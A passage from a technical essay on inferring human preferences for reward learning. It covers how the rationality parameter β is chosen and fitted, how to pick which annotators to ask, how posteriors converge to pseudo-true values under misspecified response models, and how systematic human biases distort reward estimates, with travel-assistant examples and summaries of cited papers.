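| 0.25 | 12 | 49 | 99.8% |

Halving β doubles the lead the assistant needs and roughly doubles the number of questions. For a medical decision, 27 more questions might be worth asking to avoid most of the remaining errors, but someone planning a weekend away would probably give up before answering them all.

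A low β also has a more serious problem. It makes the assistant cautious about which option a person prefers, but it exaggerates how strongly she prefers it. Suppose a user clearly prefers the faster plan, and the assistant must determine whether her preference is one unit or three. Her actual preference is one unit, her β is 1, and she picks the faster plan in 73 of 100 choices. If the assistant assumes a β of one third, it expects her to pick the faster plan 58% of the time if her preference is one unit and 73% of the time if it is three. Starting from even odds, it is 99% confident after those 100 choices that her preference is three units, and it will then spend too much of her money to save her time.

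The grid simulations show a milder version of this. Setting β too low barely affected regret, but it moved the estimated tile values further from the true ones. The researchers' explanation is that different values can lead to the same behaviour. Erring towards a low β is therefore reasonable when the estimate is only used to pick the better option, but it is a poor choice when the estimate is used to weigh the preference against a price or someone else's preferences.

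### Finding a value

The noise level implied by the common default of β = 1 depends on the scale the estimator chooses for rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a β of 1 implies that a person choosing between the best and the worst option picks the worst 27% of the time. If they run from 0 to 10, she picks it about once in 22,000 choices.

Even a β taken from data can easily be applied in the wrong units. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) treats Covid tests as noisy judges of which of two patients is healthier. It gives antigen tests a β of 1.32, which corresponds to 79% accuracy when the patients differ by one unit of utility. But the same case study assigns a utility of 8 to a patient with no symptoms and 0.5 to a patient with a fever. With that gap of 7.5 units, the same β implies about one error in 20,000 comparisons, far better than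 any antigen test.

If the rewards are known, and a person picks the better of two options a fraction p of the time when they differ by d units of reward, the estimate of β is ln[p / (1 − p)] / d. The best questions for estimating β are those she gets right about 92% of the time, because easier questions produce too few mistakes and answers to harder ones are close to random whatever her β is. Even with ideal questions, 20 answers leave a standard error of about a third of β.

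Questions with known rewards are hard to find. An assistant could ask a user to choose trips for an imaginary traveller who values an hour at $20, but she may not choose for a stranger as she would for herself. Repeating questions about her own choices avoids that problem. Chen and Liu cite 75–85% consistency in repeated gambles. If all the questions are equally hard and the errors are independent, people pick the gamble they prefer about 85–92% of the time. But from repeated answers the assistant can still estimate only the product of β and the reward difference, and a habit such as tapping the left option would make a person look more reliable than she is.

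Disagreement between people gives a rougher estimate of the noise level. Freedman and colleagues report that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three projects that trained language models on human feedback. If they all had the same preferences and found every pair equally hard, each would pick the better reply 76% to 87% of the time. But some of the disagreement surely reflects different preferences, and counting it as noise makes the estimate of β too low.

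Since none of these methods gives an exact value, an estimator can put a prior on β and average over it:

P(hypothesis | answers) = the sum over β of P(hypothesis | answers, β) × P(β | answers)

Suppose the assistant in the opening example initially considers β equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. After a 6–4 split, its confidence, averaged over the two values, is 75%, close to the correct 73% and far from the original 98%. The average is low because the split is evidence about β. A split this close happens in 34% of sessions at β = 0.5 but only 2% at β = 2, so the answers raise the probability that β = 0.5 to 94%.

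Fitting a single best β to the same answers is less safe than averaging over β. If the user happens to choose the faster plan ten times in a row, the best-fitting β is infinite and the assistant reports 100% confidence. Averaging gives 99.98%, which is still above the correct 99% for a user with a β of 0.5, but later answers can still change the conclusion.

Averaging over β cannot favour a value that the prior rules out, cannot separate β from the size of the rewards when that size is unknown, and takes more computing. Freedman and colleagues note that their method could treat β as another unknown, but they estimate it beforehand because the larger problem is harder to solve. For a short questionnaire with a few candidate rewards, the extra computing is trivial, and averaging is the best default.

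### One value or many

A single β may not suit every type of answer. In the user study, comparisons were easy and demonstrations were hard, so each needed its own value. The choice of β affects both how a robot interprets answers and what it asks. Ghosal and colleagues separated these effects by giving a simulated robot either the true values or a default for interpreting answers, and likewise for choosing what to ask, in all four combinations.

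In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons, and the default was 1 for all three. Using the true values to choose questions mattered most. The robot then asked for comparisons, and interpreting the answers with a β of 1 only made it too cautious. In another test, the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, and the default was 10 for all three. Using the true values to interpret answers mattered more in this test, because the default robot already made the sensible choice of asking mostly for demonstrations but treated them as nearly free of error.

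The best kind of question can depend on β, even when β is the same for every kind. A demonstration is a choice among all possible routes, so it is very informative when the person is careful, but a careless person will probably take one of the many routes that reveal little about their preferences. A comparison can leave those routes out. In the simulations, comparisons were more informative at low β and demonstrations at high β, so the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons is not always best.

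Reliability also varies between people and subjects. In *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022), each teacher (a person who gives feedback) has a β that depends on the question, and the learner must find out who is reliable on what. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) simplify this to one β for each combination of teacher and topic. They applied it to about 42,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, with 14 groups of annotators and 22 topics. The 308 combinations had an average of about 110 training comparisons each.

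To fix the scale, they set β to 1 for every group on the first topic. Setting it for one group would have been enough, because all the groups share the same rewards. Setting it for the other 13 assumes that every group is equally reliable on that topic. If one group is half as reliable there, the model has to use the wrong noise level for either that group or the others. A prior that pulls the β values towards each other without forcing them to be equal would be safer, especially for combinations of group and topic with few answers.

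A 2026 method goes further and sets β separately for every answer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model how likely it is that a known cognitive bias influenced a person's choice. If that probability is D, they use

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k is how sharply it falls. An answer that looks sound gets a β near 1, and one that looks biased gets a β near 0.

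They tested this on questions with known right answers, such as probability puzzles, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, a model trained with the varying β gave the right answer 67.6% of the time. Models trained with a fixed β of 0.1 or 1 scored under 2%, and the untrained model scored 42.4%. A uniformly low β could not help because it discounts sound and biased answers equally. The gain over a fixed β depended on how well the judge detected bias. It was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, but almost zero for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time.

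This method is better suited to training than to stating confidence, because β depends on which option the person chose. Suppose A is two units better than B, and β is 0.9 when the person chooses A and 0.1 when they choose B. The formula then gives A a probability of 86% and B 45%. These add up to 131%, so a posterior built from them has no clear meaning. The judge's opinion can also outweigh the person's. If someone picks A and B equally often, the best fit with these β values puts A about three units ahead.

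That may be acceptable for a probability puzzle, where A is correct. For a choice between a beach and a mountain holiday, nobody can check whether the judge was right. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and reply that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long documented errors. They also describe a 2024 method by Singhal and others that adjusts β using the estimated difficulty of the question and signals such as the time an annotator spent. They object that the method discounts people who answer a tricky question well. But if β does not depend on the option chosen, the probabilities still add up to 100%, so it is safer for an estimator that has to report its confidence.

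### Choosing whom to ask

If we know how reliable different people are, we can use that to choose whom to ask. The most reliable person is often not the best choice. Someone who never makes mistakes always picks the better of two options, so their answers show which option is better but not by how much. Answers from someone who sometimes picks the worse option also give information about the size of the gap, because mistakes are more common when the gap is small.

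The curvature of the log-likelihood, β² × p(1 − p) for each answer, measures how much information that answer gives about the reward difference d. For a given d, it is greatest when β × d is about 2.4. If two options differ by three units of reward, an answer from someone with a β of 0.8 is the most informative, and it gives about 44 times as much information about the difference as an answer from someone with a β of 3.

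*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a simulation of restaurant recommendations with 21 teachers, whose known β values ranged from 0 to 4. For each random pair of restaurants, the system asked the teacher whose answer it expected to improve its estimate the most. Across 100 questions, this worked better than always asking the most reliable teacher or picking one at random. The system first asked reliable teachers, to learn which features people liked, and then less reliable ones, to learn how much people liked those features.

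This strategy depends heavily on knowing each teacher's β. If a teacher listed at 0.8 really has a β of 0.4, the extra mistakes cause a gap of three units to be estimated as 1.5, though the two options would still be ranked correctly. When β is known only roughly, it is therefore risky to use mistakes to measure strength, and asking the most reliable teacher becomes more attractive again.

Freedman and colleagues also account for what a system gives up by asking a question. Their system recommends conferences to a student and can use a turn to ask one of three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, which kind of paper is more relevant. It earned more than systems that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped, but those systems always asked the professor with a β of 0.01, who would pick the better of two papers seven units apart in value only 52% of the time. It also did better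 than a version of itself that was assigned professors at random, which is a fairer comparison.

Liu and colleagues choose the pair of question and teacher that most reduces the overall uncertainty about the reward weights. In a simulation with 1,000 answers, the average error was 1.25, compared with 1.48 when the system chose only the questions, 2.16 when it chose only the teachers and 3.30 when it chose neither. The gain was small on the real chatbot comparisons, where replies picked by the resulting reward model had an average human rating of 69.7, against 68.7 with random selection.

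They also report that the method remained stable when they added random amounts to the β values, making them too high. But they describe adding these errors only where the system chooses questions and teachers, not where it interprets the answers, the step at which a high β causes overconfidence. The test therefore shows only that somewhat wrong values can still lead to good choices of whom to ask.

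All three methods assume that the teachers share the same preferences and differ only in reliability. If they don't, estimating β from agreement with the majority penalises people for unusual tastes. Someone who consistently wants the opposite of what most people want agrees with them less than half the time, so her best-fitting β is 0 and her answers get no weight. Freedman and colleagues warn that reliability estimates could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and suggest checking for such patterns. Asking each person some questions twice would help to distinguish carelessness from unusual tastes, because only careless people contradict themselves.

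## What the posterior converges to when the response model is wrong

Fitting β helps only if one β suits all of a person's answers. No single β suits the respondent who lapses on a tenth of questions. When two options differ by one unit of reward, she answers like someone who never lapses and has a β of 0.89, but when they differ by four units, the matching β is 0.66. If an estimator assumes a β of 1, this difference will distort its estimate of her preferences. As the answers accumulate, its posterior narrows around a wrong value. Statisticians worked out in the 1960s how to determine that value.

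### The closest wrong value

Suppose the travel assistant is estimating w, the reward this respondent attaches to an hour saved. It shows her pairs of plans that differ only in duration, by x hours. Its Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 predicts that she picks the faster plan with probability σ(wx), where σ is the logistic function. Her true w is 1, but because she lapses, she actually picks the faster plan with probability p = 0.05 + 0.9σ(x).

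The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a predicted probability q is from the true probability p:

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. It is also the average log-likelihood per answer that q loses compared with a perfect prediction, which is why it determines what the posterior converges to.

When the plans differ by four hours, she picks the faster one 93.4% of the time. The true weight of 1 predicts 98.2%, and its divergence is 0.039. A weight of 0.66 predicts 93.4%, so its divergence is zero. Each answer therefore adds 0.039, on average, to the log odds of 0.66 over the true weight. After 100 answers those odds have typically grown 50-fold, and after 2,000 answers they have grown by a factor of about 10³⁴, which is enough to outweigh any reasonable prior.

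With several weights and a mixture of questions, the same reasoning applies to the average divergence. The posterior settles on

w* = the w that minimises the average over questions of KL between p(x) and σ(w·x)

which is the pseudo-true value. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simpler condition, that x(p − σ(w*·x)) must average zero over the questions. The best-fitting model may be wrong about every single question, as long as its errors cancel when each counts in proportion to x.

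The statistician Robert Berk started this line of work with *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). He showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameter values that depends on the model, the prior's range and the real distribution of the data. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), the economist Halbert White showed that the best-fitting parameter value converges to a well-defined limit, which may or may not be the quantity the researcher wanted. Kleijn and van der Vaart then described the shape of the whole posterior around that limit in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012).

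Berk's set can contain more than one point, and his paper includes an example in which the posterior never converges. This can happen to the assistant from the opening example, which considers only two kinds of user. If a user is indifferent, both hypotheses are equally far from the truth, so her answers move the odds up and down at random. Chance leads of four or more answers are common in a long series, so the odds often move far from even. After 100 answers, the assistant is at least 98% confident in one of the hypotheses for about 76% of indifferent users. With more answers, it will eventually become just as confident in the other.

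A continuous weight avoids this problem. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers from pairwise choices how much a user values different qualities of a text, then uses these weights to combine specialised language models. The paper proves that for a Bradley-Terry model the best-fitting weights are unique if they exist, and that the posterior concentrates on them whether or not the model is right. The proof requires independent comparisons and questions that vary in every direction, so that they test every combination of weights. Miller's *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) gives similar results for a much wider class of models. His theorems are easy to apply to the logistic rule because its log-likelihood has only one peak.

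A more flexible reward function doesn't remove the problem. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the concentration result to models with infinitely many parameters. No set of Bradley-Terry rewards fits the lapsing respondent's answers about three evenly spaced options, so even an estimator with a separate reward for every plan can only find the closest approximation.

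### The width of the posterior and the real scatter

For a model that is right, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem justifies reading a credible interval as an interval with the stated coverage. The width of the posterior's normal curve then matches how much the best-fitting estimate would vary if the whole survey were repeated. Kleijn and van der Vaart's version for wrong models keeps the normal curve but loses the match. With n answers and a best-fitting estimate ŵ,

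the posterior is approximately normal, with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹/n

ŵ itself is approximately normal, with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n

H is the negative average curvature of the per-answer log-likelihood, and J is the average squared slope, both at w*. The second covariance is called the sandwich variance because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹.

We can derive it in a few steps. Let y be 1 if the person picks the first option and 0 otherwise, and let x be the first option's features minus the second's. With β = 1, each answer contributes x(y − σ(w·x)) to the slope of the log-likelihood. These contributions add up to zero at ŵ, because that is the peak. Close to w*, the average slope falls by about H for every unit that w rises, so the peak must lie at

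ŵ ≈ w* + H⁻¹ × (the average slope at w*)

The average slope at w* would be zero with unlimited answers. With n independent answers, it varies around zero with covariance J/n. Multiplying this covariance by H⁻¹ on both sides gives the sandwich covariance, H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n.

The Bradley-Terry model has

H = the average of σ(1 − σ) xxᵀ

J = the average of [p(1 − p) + (p − σ)²] xxᵀ

H contains only the model's probabilities, while J contains the real ones. The first term in J is the real variance of an answer, and the second comes from the model's error on each question. If the model is right, p equals σ, J equals H, and the sandwich reduces to H⁻¹.

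*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) explains where the second term comes from. If the assistant draws its questions at random, one user may get more questions on which the model's predictions are too high, and another more on which they are too low, so their estimates differ even if both users answer in the same way. If every user gets the same list of questions, this source of variation disappears, and only the p(1 − p) term belongs in J.

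The direction of the posterior's error depends on how the bracket in J compares with σ(1 − σ). For each question, the bracket is larger by (p − σ)(1 − 2σ). When the model predicts that the person will probably pick the better option, this quantity is positive if she is less reliable than predicted and negative if she is more reliable. Each term is multiplied by x², so questions with large differences between the options matter most.

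The lapsing respondent is less reliable than predicted on those questions. Suppose the plans differ by one hour in half her questions and by four hours in the other half. The pseudo-true weight is then 0.70. The fitted model predicts that she picks the faster plan 66.9% of the time on one-hour questions and 94.4% of the time on four-hour questions. The true rates are 70.8% and 93.4%. Her 95% intervals are about 5% too narrow and contain the pseudo-true weight 94% of the time. If the larger difference is eight hours, they are 13% too narrow and their coverage is 91%.

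Now suppose a traveller doesn't bother to work out a one-hour difference and picks at random, but always picks the faster plan when it saves four hours. With the same half-and-half mixture, the pseudo-true weight is 0.76. Her answers to the four-hour questions don't vary, although the model implies about one mistake in 22. The posterior is therefore 1.7 times as wide as it should be, and its 95% intervals contain the pseudo-true weight 99.9% of the time.

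The mismatch can be much larger in other models. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, a model is used to estimate the mean of measurements, with their standard deviation set to 1. A 95% interval then contains the true mean 67% of the time if the real standard deviation is 2, and 16% of the time if it is 10. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart, 2023) proves a version of the theorem for observations that don't all have the same distribution, which suits a questionnaire with a different pair of options in each question. It also finds that the posterior can be overconfident or too cautious.

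According to Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, no unbiased estimator of the pseudo-true value can have a smaller variance than the sandwich when the true model is unknown. A posterior narrower than the sandwich therefore implies more precision than even the most efficient such estimator could achieve.

### Why coverage falls to zero

So far, coverage has meant how often the interval contains the pseudo-true value. A user of the assistant cares whether it contains her real preference, and an interval of exactly the right width to cover the pseudo-true value can miss her real preference almost every time.

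If the assistant asks the lapsing respondent only one-hour questions, the model can match her 70.8% exactly, so J equals H and the interval has the right width. But its centre converges to 0.89 instead of 1. The standard error shrinks as about 2.2/√n, while the error of 0.11 remains however many questions she answers.

| One-hour questions answered | Standard error | Coverage of the true weight by 95% intervals |
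|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 91% |
| 500 | 0.10 | 77% |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 35% |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | under 0.1% |

With four-hour questions, the error is 0.34 and coverage is already close to zero after 500 answers. Any fixed error in the centre, however small, also brings coverage close to zero once the standard error is much smaller than that error.

Few travellers will answer 500 questions. After ten one-hour questions the standard error is 0.70, so an error of 0.11 hardly matters. The problem is more serious for estimates that pool many people's answers, as with the 42,000 chatbot comparisons in Liu and colleagues' study. At that scale, the stated uncertainty can be much smaller than the error caused by a mild flaw in the response model.

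A good prior only delays the failure. Suppose the assistant starts with a normal prior centered on the right weight, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 2,000 one-hour questions, its estimate has typically moved to 0.91, with an interval from 0.82 to 0.99. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) makes the general point that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data usually can't fix a wrong model.

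A simulation can't reveal this failure if its users follow the assumed model. Shen and colleagues ran such a simulation, also drawing the users' weights from the assumed prior. Their 90% intervals covered the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. Intervals computed from the prior alone had similar coverage and width.

### The target depends on the questions

The lapsing respondent's weight on an hour is fixed, but the pseudo-true value changes with the stakes, meaning the reward difference between the options. The next table shows where the posterior settles if every question has the same stakes, along with a typical 95% interval after 2,000 answers.

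| Stakes | Pseudo-true weight | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.72 to 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.62 to 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.34 to 0.39 |

The intervals for stakes of 1 and 4 exclude the true weight, and they also exclude each other. Two researchers who studied the same person with the same model could each report a precise result and have no idea why they disagreed. (The interval at stakes of 1 only just misses the truth, and by chance it would include it in about a third of repetitions.)

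The estimated weight falls at high stakes because the log-likelihood heavily penalizes answers the model considers improbable. At stakes of 8, the lapsing respondent makes mistakes far more often than the true weight of 1 predicts. Each mistake reduces the log-likelihood of the true weight by about 8 units, and only a lower weight makes such mistakes more probable under the model. Jewson describes this as a general weakness of the Kullback-Leibler target. The penalty grows without limit as the predicted probability of an observation approaches zero, so a few unexpected observations can change the estimate a great deal.

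*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) gives a more familiar example of the same effect. When a researcher fits a straight line to a curved relationship, the slope depends on which part of the curve the data come from, whereas the slope of a straight relationship is the same everywhere. The paper concludes that ignoring the distribution of the explanatory variables is dangerous when the model is wrong. Buja and colleagues define a target as well-specified if it stays the same wherever the researcher chooses to observe responses. By that definition, the lapsing respondent's weight on an hour is misspecified, even though a model fitted at any single level of stakes reproduces her answers perfectly.

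The dependence on questions does the most harm when an estimator compares two attributes. Suppose the respondent values an hour and $20 equally, with a weight of 1 on each. The assistant asks 2,000 questions about plans that differ only by one hour and 2,000 about plans that differ only by $80, perhaps because those are typical differences between the trips it sells. The stakes are 1 for time and 4 for money, so it estimates weights of 0.89 for time and 0.66 for money. It concludes that an hour is worth about $27 to her, with a 95% interval from $24 to $30, and that she values an hour at more than $20 with 99.998% probability. If it had asked about four-hour and $20 differences instead, it would have put the value of an hour at about $15.

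Neither figure comes from a bias towards time or money, because her lapses are equally likely to favour either option and the assistant asked as many questions about one attribute as about the other. If an assistant also chooses the stakes as it asks questions, the pseudo-true value changes with its choices.

### Whether the pseudo-true value is worth knowing

Some statisticians would object that this treats a useful summary as a failure. All models are approximations, and the best approximation can still be worth estimating. Buja and colleagues, who take this view, treat the best-fitting parameters as descriptions of the data that are defined whether or not the model is right. They separate the question of how to define such a quantity from whether it means anything in a particular case.

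The argument works well for prediction. If the assistant only has to forecast answers to more questions of the same kind, the pseudo-true weight gives the best forecasts its model allows, as measured by log-likelihood. For the lapsing respondent with one-hour questions, those forecasts are exactly right. But they get worse when the questions change. A weight of 0.89, learned from one-hour questions, predicts that she will pick the slower plan 2.8% of the time when the plans differ by four hours, but she picks it 6.6% of the time.

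The pseudo-true value can also equal the true one. Koers and colleagues study a simplified model that assumes normally distributed data when the real distribution is more complicated. The model has the correct means and covariances, so the posterior still converges to the true parameter, and only the posterior's width can be wrong.

For preferences, it may be enough to estimate the ratios of the weights correctly, if their overall size is arbitrary. Asking about time and money at the same stakes would give the lapsing respondent a weight of 0.89 on both, and the assistant would correctly value an hour at $20. But equal stakes are hard to arrange without already knowing her weights. Suppose she cares twice as much about an hour as about $20, with weights of 2 and 1, and the assistant asks about differences of two hours and $40. These questions look balanced, but the stakes are 4 for time and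 2 for money. The estimated weights are 1.32 and 0.84, so her preferences seem more equal than they are, and an hour seems worth $32 instead of $40.

David Freedman raised a broader objection to relying on best-fitting parameters in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012). The sandwich adds little when the model is nearly correct, because the usual standard errors are then nearly correct too, and when the model is badly wrong it may give the right variance for a parameter that nobody has a reason to care about. The lapsing respondent is an example of the second problem. At a single level of stakes, the sandwich and the ordinary variance are identical, and both accurately describe the uncertainty about 0.89 or 0.66. The sandwich can therefore correct the width of an interval, but not where it is centered.

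Whether 0.66 is a mistake depends on why the person gives those answers. The estimates of 0.89 per $20 for a $20 difference and 0.66 per $20 for an $80 difference could come from someone who never lapses but cares less about each additional dollar. Saving $20 would be worth 0.89 units of reward to her, and saving $80 would be worth 2.65, which is less than four times as much. For her, the choice rule is right and the assumption of a linear reward is wrong. She has no single true weight on money, and 0.66 is a sensible average for decisions about $80, though it would undervalue money in decisions about $20.

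If she lapses, however, 0.66 is wrong for every decision. An assistant that values her time at $27 an hour would pay $24 to save her an hour that she values at $20. The two explanations fit the answers about $20 and $80 equally well, but they predict different answers if the assistant splits the $80 into four steps of $20 and asks about each separately. A person who cares less about each additional dollar would answer the later steps less consistently than the first, while the lapsing respondent would answer all four with the same consistency.

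## Allowing for systematic errors that no noise level describes

Unlike lapses, which favour neither option, many human mistakes favour one. Suppose a railcard costs a traveller two units of reward today and saves her three units over the next year. Buying it is better by one unit, but she is short-sighted and counts later savings at half their value, so the card seems half a unit worse than no card. She buys it 38% of the time. No β can describe this, because under the Boltzmann rule even the most careless person picks the better option at least half the time.

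If the estimator assumes a β of 1 and leaves the reward free, the Bradley-Terry model fits her answers perfectly with a reward difference of −0.5. After 100 answers, the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to −0.1, and the true value of 1 is seven standard errors from the estimate.

### How different errors move the estimate

A bias that affects both options equally does little harm. If the traveller compares two railcards that cost the same today and differ only in later savings, her short-sightedness halves the difference between them, which has the same effect as halving β. The bias causes problems when a question involves a trade-off between something it affects and something it doesn't, such as later savings and money today.

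In each row of the next table, option A's true reward is one unit higher (on average, in the last row), and the estimator assumes that β is 1.

| Source of error | Example | Chance of choosing A | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | The railcard | 38% | −0.5 |
| Distorted probability | A tight connection saves 2 units but has a 5% chance of costing 20. She treats the 5% as 12%. | 40% | −0.4 |
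| False belief about an outcome | A distant hotel is 3 units cheaper and the bus ride costs her 2. She thinks it will cost 4. | 27% | −1.0 |
| False belief about the assistant | Letting the assistant rebook saves 3 units, and its errors cost 2. She expects them to cost 3.2. | 45% | −0.2 |
| Option never considered | The better of two hotels is on a second page, which she opens one time in four. | 18% | −1.5 |
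| Two people pooled | A is 4 units better for one user of a shared account and 2 units worse for the other. | 55% | 0.2 |

As with the user who tends to tap left, repeating the same question gives no sign that anything is wrong.

Some of the errors are easy to remove once identified. If the assistant records whether the traveller opened the second page, it can use only the occasions when she saw both hotels. On those occasions she picks the better one 73% of the time, which gives the correct difference of 1. The assistant can correct a false belief about the bus by showing her the timetable. Short-sightedness and distorted probabilities are harder to remove because they are part of how she decides, so the response model has to include them.

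### What a wrong model of bias does to the posterior

Measuring the damage in real people is hard because nobody can look up their true rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people instead. They generated 20 random worlds with ten states each. In each state, the simulated person chooses between two actions, and each action leads by chance to one of two next states. Three of the states give a reward of unknown size, with four possible values each, which makes 64 possible combinations.

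A rational person in such a world follows the Bellman equation. It defines the value of a state as the expected sum of the next reward and the value of the state that follows, under the best available action:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γ × V(s′)]

P is the probability of reaching the next state s′, r is the reward for the move, and γ is the discount on later rewards, here 0.99. Chan and colleagues created each bias by changing one part of the equation. A lower γ, or a limit on how many steps the person looks ahead, makes her short-sighted. Raising the probabilities to a high power and rescaling them makes her treat the most likely outcome as nearly certain, which psychologists call the illusion of control. Multiplying the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows with the outcome's value makes her optimistic. Other changes make her feel losses more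 than gains or judge an experience by its most intense moment.

A robot then observed up to 30 of the person's moves and calculated the posterior over the 64 rewards exactly, so computational errors could not explain a bad result. The researchers scored the robot by log loss, the average of −ln of the probability it gave to the true reward, which we also used to compare wrong values of β. If all 64 rewards are equally likely initially, a robot that learns nothing scores ln 64, or 4.16.

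Log loss exposes misplaced confidence because one very confident mistake can outweigh many correct answers. Suppose a robot gives the true reward a probability of 99% in nine runs and 10⁻²⁰ in a tenth. Its average log loss is 4.6, which is worse than the prior's, even though the robot usually identifies the right reward.

When the robot assumed that a biased person was a Boltzmann chooser with a β of 10, its log loss could be higher than if it had kept its prior. The choice of model mattered far more than which bias the person had. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't plan enough steps ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. The robot concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β limits the damage from some of these biases, but not from over-optimism.

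In many cases, the robot did much better when it knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong than when it used the Boltzmann assumption. Assuming one kind of short-sightedness, such as a low γ, helped even when the person had another, such as a limit on the number of steps. The railcard example shows why. Suppose the assistant knows that the card costs two units and has to estimate the later savings, which are really worth three. She counts later savings at only 50% of their value, so the assistant estimates 1.5 if it ignores her short-sightedness. If it assumes that she counts them at 70%, it estimates 2.1, which is still too low but enough to conclude correctly that the card is worth buying.

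The same correction would mislead the assistant about a far-sighted traveller who values the savings at 1.5 units and gives identical answers. Each simulated person had a single bias that the robot could be told about, but real people have several at once, some of them still unknown.

A known bias can also make someone's behaviour more informative. Chan and colleagues simulated a robot inferring which of four possible rewards a driver had. The prior scored 1.39, where lower is better. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, she merged into traffic in much the same way whatever her reward, so the robot learned almost nothing and scored 1.38. When she planned only three steps ahead, she left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the score improved to 0.69. For every bias except the one about gains and losses, the robot learned more at some strength of the bias than it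 did from a perfectly rational person, provided that it knew the bias exactly.

### When a small error in the model stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate the response model has to be and proved one discouraging and one encouraging result.

The discouraging theorem covers tasks in which people choose from a continuous range. For any assumed model and any set of observed choices, it constructs a hypothetical person whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model is arbitrarily small and for whom each observed choice is the most likely one. Yet the squared distance between the estimated reward and that person's true reward is more than half the largest possible.

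Suppose an assistant offers a slider from "cheapest" to "fastest", and people who want cheap trips very occasionally stop it in an interval around one point near the fast end. The interval is so narrow that the probability density there can be higher than anywhere else, even though the total probability of stopping there is negligible. The assumed model is therefore almost perfect. But if the assistant observes exactly that point, it concludes that a user who wants cheap trips wants fast ones.

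Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to lie exactly where the observations fall. It also can't happen in a choice between two options, because a model with a small divergence must give each answer nearly the right probability.

The encouraging theorem adds an assumption called strong log-concavity. As the reward parameters change, the log-probability of every action must curve downward with at least some strength c. The estimate then satisfies

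the average squared error of the estimate ≤ (2/c) × the average divergence

With many answers, the assumed model at the true reward fits worse than a perfect description by exactly the divergence, so the best-fitting reward can improve the fit by no more than that. If the log-likelihood has curvature of at least c, moving a distance x from its peak lowers it by at least cx²/2. The true reward is therefore at most √(2 × divergence / c) from the peak, and halving this limit requires a divergence four times smaller.

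For the lapsing respondent, the usefulness of this argument depends on the questions. When the plans differ by four hours, the divergence is 0.039 and c is 0.28 between the estimate and the true weight, so the error can be at most 0.53. It is really 0.34. When they differ by eight hours, the divergence is 0.20 and c is only 0.02, because the logistic curve is nearly flat for such easy questions. The limit is then 4.4, which is no help when the true weight is 1. (Strictly, she falls outside the theorem, which also requires her real behaviour to be log-concave. Her chance of a mistake levels off at 5%, so its logarithm stops curving downward. The many-answers argument needs only the assumed model to curve.)

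Log-concavity can fail in simple tasks. In a small grid example from the paper, moving up is the best action if a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The move is then consistent with two separate ranges, and a small error in the model could shift the estimate from one to the other.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence in terms of the size of a particular bias, but the constants are very large. In their gridworld, which has five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount of 0.98, the bound is 75,000 times the error in the person's beliefs about where moves lead. Their experiments are therefore better evidence than these bounds.

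In three gridworlds, a simulated person headed for a goal. Her route passed lava and a closer stopping point with a smaller reward, and 30% of her moves went in the wrong direction. She either underestimated this risk or was short-sighted. The error in the estimated reward increased gradually with the divergence. The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander with simulated players who misjudged the engines or were still learning. In this video game, the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the unknown reward was the pad's position.

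They then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A policy trained to imitate their pooled play served as the true human. The learner modeled the human as various mixtures of this policy and a near-optimal one, and its error shrank as the imitation policy's share increased. This is encouraging, but the test made steady improvement likely because each successive mixture was closer to the true policy. Error may not shrink when a researcher adds one real bias to a model but leaves out another.

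### Why both results can be right

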